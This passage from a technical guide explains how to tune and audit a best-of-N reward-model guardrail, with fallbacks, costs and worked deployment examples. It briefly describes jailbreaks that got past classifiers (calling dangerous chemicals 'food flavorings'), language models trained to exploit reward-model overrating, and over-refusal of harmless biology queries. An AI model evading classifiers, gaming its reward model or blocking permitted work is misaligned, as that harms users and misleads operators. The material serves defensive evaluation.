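Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 raises the weight on cost more than tenfold, so the ranking depends almost entirely on cost rather than helpfulness. No weight can meet a budget of −5, because the model's responses aren't safe enough.

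A budget for the average cost allows some very harmful responses if the others are safe enough. If 95 responses have a cost of −5 and five have a cost of 15, the average is −4. A guardrail therefore needs a threshold for each response. Some response also always has the highest combined score, so selecting by that score alone never withholds a response.

Chittepu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry method to train their cost model on pairwise comparisons. This leaves the zero point of the cost scale arbitrary, so a given budget doesn't correspond to any particular level of safety. They chose budgets of −4 for the Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, based on how each model already scored. The arbitrary zero point doesn't affect which response to a given prompt wins at a fixed λ.

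The benefit also depended on the evaluator. When two public models scored the responses, one for helpfulness and one for harm, the calibrated harm penalty gave the best balance of any method that left the language model unchanged. Fine-tuning the model under a safety constraint did better still. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed between penalties of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the public models. The gain might also partly reflect similarities between the harm model used to pick the responses and the one used to evaluate them. Human ratings would help to decide between these explanations.

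Automatically fitting the balance between safety and usefulness can also make results worse. Khattar and colleagues fitted one pair of weights for each type of verifier error. For errors in object positions, the fit gave the safety score a weight of zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. For a verifier that underestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. Both measures improved only for the third type of error, and only slightly.

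### Improve the filter or the ranking model

A better filter removes more unsafe responses before the ranking model ranks them. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response, and a better filter cuts that share to 0.1%. At N = 100, the chance of selecting an unsafe response falls from 63% to about 10%. At N = 1,000, it is back to 63%, so the better filter allows more sampling, but not unlimited sampling. Making an existing filter stricter has a similar effect, but it also blocks more good responses.

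Changing the ranking model can be just as effective. Replacing Beaver with Skywork halved unsafe selections at N = 256, with the same filter and the same responses. This is also easy to try, because an operator can rescore a stored pool with several reward models and reuse the labels. The comparison should use the N planned for deployment. At N = 1 there is only one response to rank, so Beaver and Skywork would have given the same result.

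## Choose an operating point for a deployment and check that it holds

The threshold, number of responses, batch size and fallback affect one another. An operator can choose them together by estimating the value per prompt of each combination.

### One objective, measured against the fallback

The fallback makes a convenient zero point, since the user gets it whenever the guardrail withholds everything. Let v be how much better an acceptable response is than the fallback, and b how much worse an unacceptable one is. The guardrail's average value per prompt is then

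V = v × A − b × F − c × D − w × T

Here A is the share of prompts that get an acceptable response and F the share that get an unacceptable one. D is the average number of responses drawn, c the cost of generating and scoring one, T the average wait in seconds, and w the cost of each second of waiting. A prompt whose response is withheld adds nothing to the first two terms but still uses computation and time.

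Jacobson and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each response and each second, but they measure quality by percentile. A percentile is never negative, so their objective can't show that withholding a response is better than delivering it.

*Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that responds to a multiple-choice question with one answer, a set of plausible answers, or none. Its cost function penalizes errors, large sets and abstentions, but it penalizes every wrong answer equally. A guardrail for free text needs a separate b, because a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a clumsy sentence.

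### What the fallback changes

A better fallback lowers v and raises b, so the threshold should be stricter. In a hypothetical support chatbot, a good answer is worth $6 to the company and a bad one costs it $20. The last column uses the break-even ratios from the film review test, which are worked out below.

| Fallback | Worth | v | b | b/v | Best choice at the film review error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
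| Bare refusal | −$1.00 | $7.00 | $19.00 | 2.7 | Threshold at zero |
| Stock reply with a link to the refund form | $1.00 | $5.00 | $21.00 | 4.2 | Guardrail |
| Human agent, after staff time and waiting | $2.00 | $4.00 | $22.00 | 5.5 | Guardrail |
| Stronger model, right 95% of the time | $4.60 | $1.40 | $24.60 | 17.6 | Send every prompt to the fallback |

In the last row, the stronger model is so good that the weaker one isn't worth running.

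The table assumes that each fallback is worth the same on every prompt. A stronger model will probably do worse on prompts that the weaker one failed on, so the operator should measure its accuracy on withheld prompts as well as on all traffic. A human agent's value falls as the queue grows.

The fallback can also be a less capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some risky topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic kept almost all biology queries from reaching Fable 5, accepting many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. In the objective, b was very large, and v was small for most biology questions because the older model could answer them competently.

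The size of v is hard to estimate from public benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The gap doesn't measure the effect of diversion on the pass rate, because the two groups contained different tasks. Measuring that effect would require running both models on the diverted tasks.

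### Break-even ratios from the film review test

Rho and Lee's counts from the film review test show how the best choice depends on b/v. Compared with best-of-32 and a threshold at zero, the guardrail delivered 486 fewer acceptable responses and 147 fewer unacceptable ones. Ignoring computation, it is better when

147b > 486v, or b > 3.3v

If an acceptable response is worth v, an option becomes worse than never answering once the harm from an unacceptable response exceeds v times the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable responses delivered. That limit is 7.3v (1,539/210) for best-of-32 with a zero threshold, 16.7v (1,053/63) for the guardrail, and only 4.2v for plain best-of-32. The guardrail is better than plain best-of-32 once the harm exceeds 1.7v.

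| Cost of an unacceptable response | Best of the four |
|---|---|
| Below 0.42v | Plain best-of-32 |
| 0.42v to 3.3v | Best-of-32 with a threshold at zero |
| 3.3v to 16.7v | Guardrail |
| Above 16.7v | Never answer |

The upper limit of 16.7v rests on 63 false acceptances, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 13v to 22v.

An operator with labelled winners can try every threshold instead of only two. For each one, the operator multiplies the number of acceptable winners above it by v, subtracts b times the number of unacceptable ones, and keeps the threshold with the highest total. At that threshold, delivering a borderline response is worth exactly as much as withholding it, which means that its chance of being acceptable is

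b / (v + b)

This is 50% when b equals v, 77% when b is 3.3v and 94% when b is 16.7v. For a single response and a well-calibrated reward model, the corresponding threshold is ln(b/v). A threshold of zero is therefore right only when the harm from a bad response equals the benefit from a good one. The threshold needs to be higher when selecting the best of many responses.

### Add the price of computation

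Best-of-32 always draws 32 responses, while the guardrail drew between 23.1 and 26.6 on average. A penalty for each response drawn therefore favours the guardrail over best-of-32, but favours not sampling at all over both.

| Price per response | Guardrail beats the zero threshold above | Guardrail is worse than never answering above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3v | 16.7v |
| 0.001v | 3.2v | 16v |
| 0.01v | 2.1v to 2.6v | 8.3v to 9.4v |
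| 0.02v | 0.9v at the lowest | 2.1v at the highest |

At a cost of 0.02v per draw, the guardrail has a useful range only if its true number of draws is near the low end of the estimate. Above about 0.024v per draw, 32 draws cost more than the acceptable responses are worth, even if the unacceptable ones do no harm.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the current price of a leading model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A 500-token prompt with a 300-token response costs 1.6 cents, so drawing 32 responses costs 51 cents if the provider charges for the prompt each time. If a good answer is worth $5 more than the fallback, each draw costs about 0.003v, and the guardrail's range hardly changes and runs from about 3v to 14v. If a good answer is worth only 50 cents more, drawing 32 responses costs more than the good answer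 would add.

The price per response also affects how many to draw. Drawing a single response with a zero threshold gave about half as many false acceptances as best-of-32, but Rho and Lee don't report how many acceptable responses it delivered. At a price of 0.01v, drawing one response instead of 32 saves 620v over the 2,000 results. Drawing one would then be the better choice if it delivered at least 919 acceptable responses, even if unacceptable ones did no harm. If the harm from each unacceptable response, b, were 3v, 601 would be enough.

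### A medical information service

Rho and Lee name medical information bots as a use for the guardrail setting. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, except the token prices used to calculate the cost of a draw.

A health insurer's chatbot answers general questions about medicines, and its fallback is a nurse who calls back within the hour. A good answer is worth $10, whether it comes from the chatbot or the nurse. The nurse's time and the patient's wait cost $7, so the fallback is worth $3. An unacceptable answer costs $200 on average. Compared with the fallback, a good chatbot answer therefore gains $7 (v) and an unacceptable one loses $203 (b), so b is 29 times v. At the film review error rates, the insurer should leave every question to the nurse.

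Suppose the insurer's own tests give better results. On 80% of questions, 70% of the chatbot's responses are acceptable. On the other 20%, none are, because the answer depends on the patient's records. The insurer sets the threshold where at least 97% of borderline winners are acceptable. Half of acceptable responses and 0.2% of unacceptable ones pass it, and the acceptable ones that pass always rank above the unacceptable ones. Generating and scoring each response costs 2 cents.

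| N | Questions given an acceptable answer | Questions given an unacceptable answer | Gain per question over the nurse alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.09% | $1.76 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.21% | $4.09 |
| 8 | 77% | 0.34% | $4.58 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.63% | $3.99 |
| 32 | 80% | 1.24% | $2.44 |

Eight responses give the highest value. Beyond eight, the extra false passes cost more than the extra good answers are worth. This result is sensitive to the estimated harm. If an unacceptable answer cost $2,000, the best N at this threshold would be three and the gain would be only 39 cents, so the insurer would need a stricter threshold or a better reward model.

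The insurer should probably draw all eight responses at once. Two batches of four would save about 5 cents per question on average, but some patients would wait longer and calibration would be more complicated (see the section on thresholds). Claude's fast mode could also shorten the wait, since it generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If a batch of eight normally takes five seconds, fast mode adds about 13 cents and saves at most three seconds, so it is worthwhile only if saving a second is worth more than 4 cents.

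An insurer may also have a fixed limit on unacceptable answers, whatever their average cost. If the limit is 0.1% of questions, eight draws at this threshold exceed it, with a rate of 0.34%. Raising the threshold would withhold more good answers on every topic. It may be better to send questions about a patient's own records straight to the nurse, without drawing any answers. If a simple rule identified three quarters of these questions and no others, the rate of unacceptable answers would fall to just under 0.1%, without losing any good answers.

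### A draft summariser

The second deployment is an internal tool that drafts summaries of long documents for employees, who read and edit every draft. Rho and Lee recommend the accelerator setting for such tasks. The values here are also illustrative.

A good draft saves an employee $2 of time, and a bad one wastes $1 before the employee discards it. If no draft passes the threshold, the employee writes the summary by hand. Because the ratio of the loss from a bad draft to the savings from a good one (b/v) is 0.5, a threshold that is too strict does more damage than one that is too lenient.

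Each document has 10,000 tokens, so a draw at Claude's prices costs 8 cents for input and about 1 cent for a 300-token summary. Scoring brings the total to about 10 cents. Each draw also takes five seconds of the employee's time, at 1 cent a second, so one more draw costs about 15 cents.

Suppose that the reward model makes no mistakes, and that 60% of drafts are acceptable for 90% of documents but none are acceptable for the other 10%. The tool draws one draft at a time and stops at the first that scores above zero. After four failures, the next draft has an 11% chance of passing, which is worth 22 cents. After five, the chance is 5%, worth 10 cents, so the tool should stop.

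This procedure takes two draws and ten seconds on average, and costs 30 cents in total. A single batch of five would find acceptable drafts just as often but would cost 55 cents. The long document makes each draw more expensive here than in the medical service, which has short prompts, so the saving is worth the wait.

With a real reward model, a draft that scores below zero may still be usable. Since b is half of v, a draft is worth showing if it has at least a one-in-three chance of being acceptable, which corresponds to a calibrated score of about −0.7. After five failed draws, the tool could therefore show the best draft if it scores above −0.7, labeled as having failed the automatic check. The label might let employees discard bad drafts faster, which would lower b and justify showing even weaker ones.

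These settings suit only documents whose readers will notice mistakes. If employees forwarded summaries of contracts without checking them, b could be hundreds of dollars, and the tool would need a guardrail more like the medical one.

### One response and an output classifier

Many operators will compare the guardrail with a design that uses less compute, in which the model generates one response and a classifier blocks it if necessary. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's classifiers for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal during a month of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026.

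A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then used a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to refuse. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, cites an Anthropic estimate that the system adds roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

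Anthropic's earlier system used much more computation. Anthropic reports that it added 23.7% to computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% may overstate the improvement, because a version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of production queries in Cunningham and colleagues' own side-by-side comparison.

Anthropic has since released stronger models with stricter safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't comparable with 0.05% of queries. The September system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

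Google uses a similar two-stage design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. Traffic that scores between them goes to a language model that takes more computation to run, so widening the gap increases both the amount of checking and the computation used. *Exstill* reports that Google's probe passes on about 8% of traffic. Some monitoring takes more computation. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses a significant amount to check all tool-using work by its Astra model for misaligned behaviour.

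Best-of-8 adds 700% to the cost of generating responses, before any scoring, so it has to be much more useful than a classifier to justify the expense. It is in the medical example, where it raises the share of questions with a passing response from 28% to 78%. But if a classifier blocks only 0.05% of responses, there are almost no blocked responses for resampling to replace.

The two designs are also built to detect different problems. Anthropic's classifiers detect a narrow set of dangerous subjects and would not flag a false statement about refunds. The guardrail in the film review test withheld acceptable responses in 27% of cases, but it was judging general acceptability, which is much harder to define.

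Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers check a response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through, so the user can start reading before the response is finished. A best-of-N guardrail must score a complete response before showing any of it, so a chatbot user waits longer for the first words.

The designs work well together. A lightweight classifier can screen every exchange for serious harm, and a guardrail can resample only where ordinary quality is poor. An operator could draw a second response only when the first one fails, so that easy prompts need little extra compute. But when the classifier flags a dangerous request, the system should refuse rather than resample, because each new response gives an attacker another chance to get a harmful answer.

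The scoring model should see the whole conversation in either design. In tests of Anthropic's earlier system, attackers got past a classifier that read only the output by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A new classifier that read each response together with its prompt had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but cost 50% more to run.

### Test before launch

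Rates measured on public data may not carry over to a deployment, so a good first step is to run the guardrail silently on real traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and record what it would have delivered. They tuned two classifier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries.

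**The judges should be independent.** They shouldn't have labeled the training data and, as in the diagnostic test of plain best-of-N, they shouldn't see the scores. The sample should mix delivered and withheld responses so that judges can't guess what the guardrail decided. A medical service needs clinicians who can look up the correct answer. It also helps to include some responses known to be bad, to estimate how many failures the judges miss. If they catch 40 of 50, they miss about a fifth, and the operator should divide the measured failure rate by 0.8.

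The audit should cover withheld prompts as well as delivered responses, because checking only delivered responses would miss the false rejections. For each withheld prompt, the judges need to read only the highest-scoring response. They should also check what the fallback gave the user, since v and b depend on it.

An audit must cover enough responses to confirm a low failure rate. If judges find no failures in 3,000 delivered responses, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a true rate of 0.1% would produce no failures only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, n responses without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

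A test that allows no failures also rejects many guardrails that meet the limit. A guardrail with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass such a test on 3,000 responses only 22% of the time. With 20,000 responses, the operator can allow 12 failures and still show that the rate is below 0.1%, and the same guardrail would pass 79% of the time. The operator must fix the sample size and the allowed number of failures in advance, because enlarging the sample until the guardrail passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

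**Results should be reported by prompt type.** An average over sessions was of little use to biologists judging Fable 5, because it blocked almost all their queries at launch. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and that questions about symptoms and lab results now get through far more often.

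Cunningham and colleagues found a similar difference between a probe and a larger classifier tuned to the same overall refusal rate. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Input length can matter as much as topic. *Exstill* reports that the hardest part of Google's work on its probes was moving from short inputs to long ones.

Each type needs its own sample. If 3,000 audited responses are split equally among ten types and contain no failures, each type has only 300 responses, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. The operator should therefore audit more responses from the riskiest types, then weight the results by each type's share of traffic to get the overall failure rate.

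The responses used to choose the settings can't also show that the settings work, because the operator picked whichever combination looked best on them. Tayebati and colleagues' procedure scores each trial setting on a test set and uses the scores to guide its tuning, so anyone who copies it needs another set that wasn't used for tuning.

**Deliberate attacks need a separate test**, because a random sample of ordinary traffic contains few skilled attackers. Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version of its classifiers over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability. Even extensive testing can miss vulnerabilities. In the main test of an earlier two-stage version, testers found no universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the dangerous questions in the test. Experts working outside that test then found some, using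 automated tools and considerable effort.

### Watch for changes in use

After launch, a few measurements are cheap enough to collect on every prompt.

| Warning sign | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery rate falls | Harder prompts, a worse language model, or a change in the reward model's scale | The best withheld responses, by prompt type |
| The delivery rate rises | A better language model, or a reward model that now overrates it | Newly delivered responses on prompts that used to fail |
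| Scores crowd just above the threshold | Prompts or training that have adapted to the reward model | Responses that barely passed |
| The system draws its last batch more often | More hard prompts, or users who keep pressing "try again" | Repeated requests from the same users |
| Users complain about approved responses | False acceptances | Every response on the same topic, not just those that drew complaints |
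| Users rephrase or leave after the fallback | False rejections, or a poor fallback | Withheld responses and the fallback itself |

The delivery rate can rise without the responses getting better. Further training against the same reward model may teach the language model to produce whatever that reward model overrates. More responses will then pass, and many will score just above the threshold if the training stopped rewarding higher scores at that point.

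The operator should decide in advance how large a change in the delivery rate requires action. With 1,000 questions a day and a delivery rate of 78%, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 1.3 points, so a fall to 74% is unlikely to be chance. If the rate falls to 70%, the nurses in the medical example get 36% more calls, and longer queues make the fallback less useful.

Complaints reveal wrongly blocked requests much better than wrongly approved responses. Constantin reports that Fable 5 users complained about blocks on harmless requests, some of which stopped their sessions midway. Those users knew something had gone wrong, but a patient who gets a confident, wrong answer about a medicine may never find out. A lack of complaints about approved responses is therefore weak evidence that they are acceptable.

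Regular audits have to fill that gap, but small ones detect only large changes. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, an audit of 100 delivered responses a week has a 63% chance of finding a failure in the first week and a 95% chance within three. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% could go unnoticed for months. The operator can improve the chance of finding failures by auditing more responses from hard topics and from just above the threshold, where failures are most likely.

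The operator also needs a plan for warnings that turn out to be real. The quickest response is to raise the threshold or send the affected type of prompt straight to the fallback. Either can take effect within minutes, while people look for the cause and collect labels for a new calibration.
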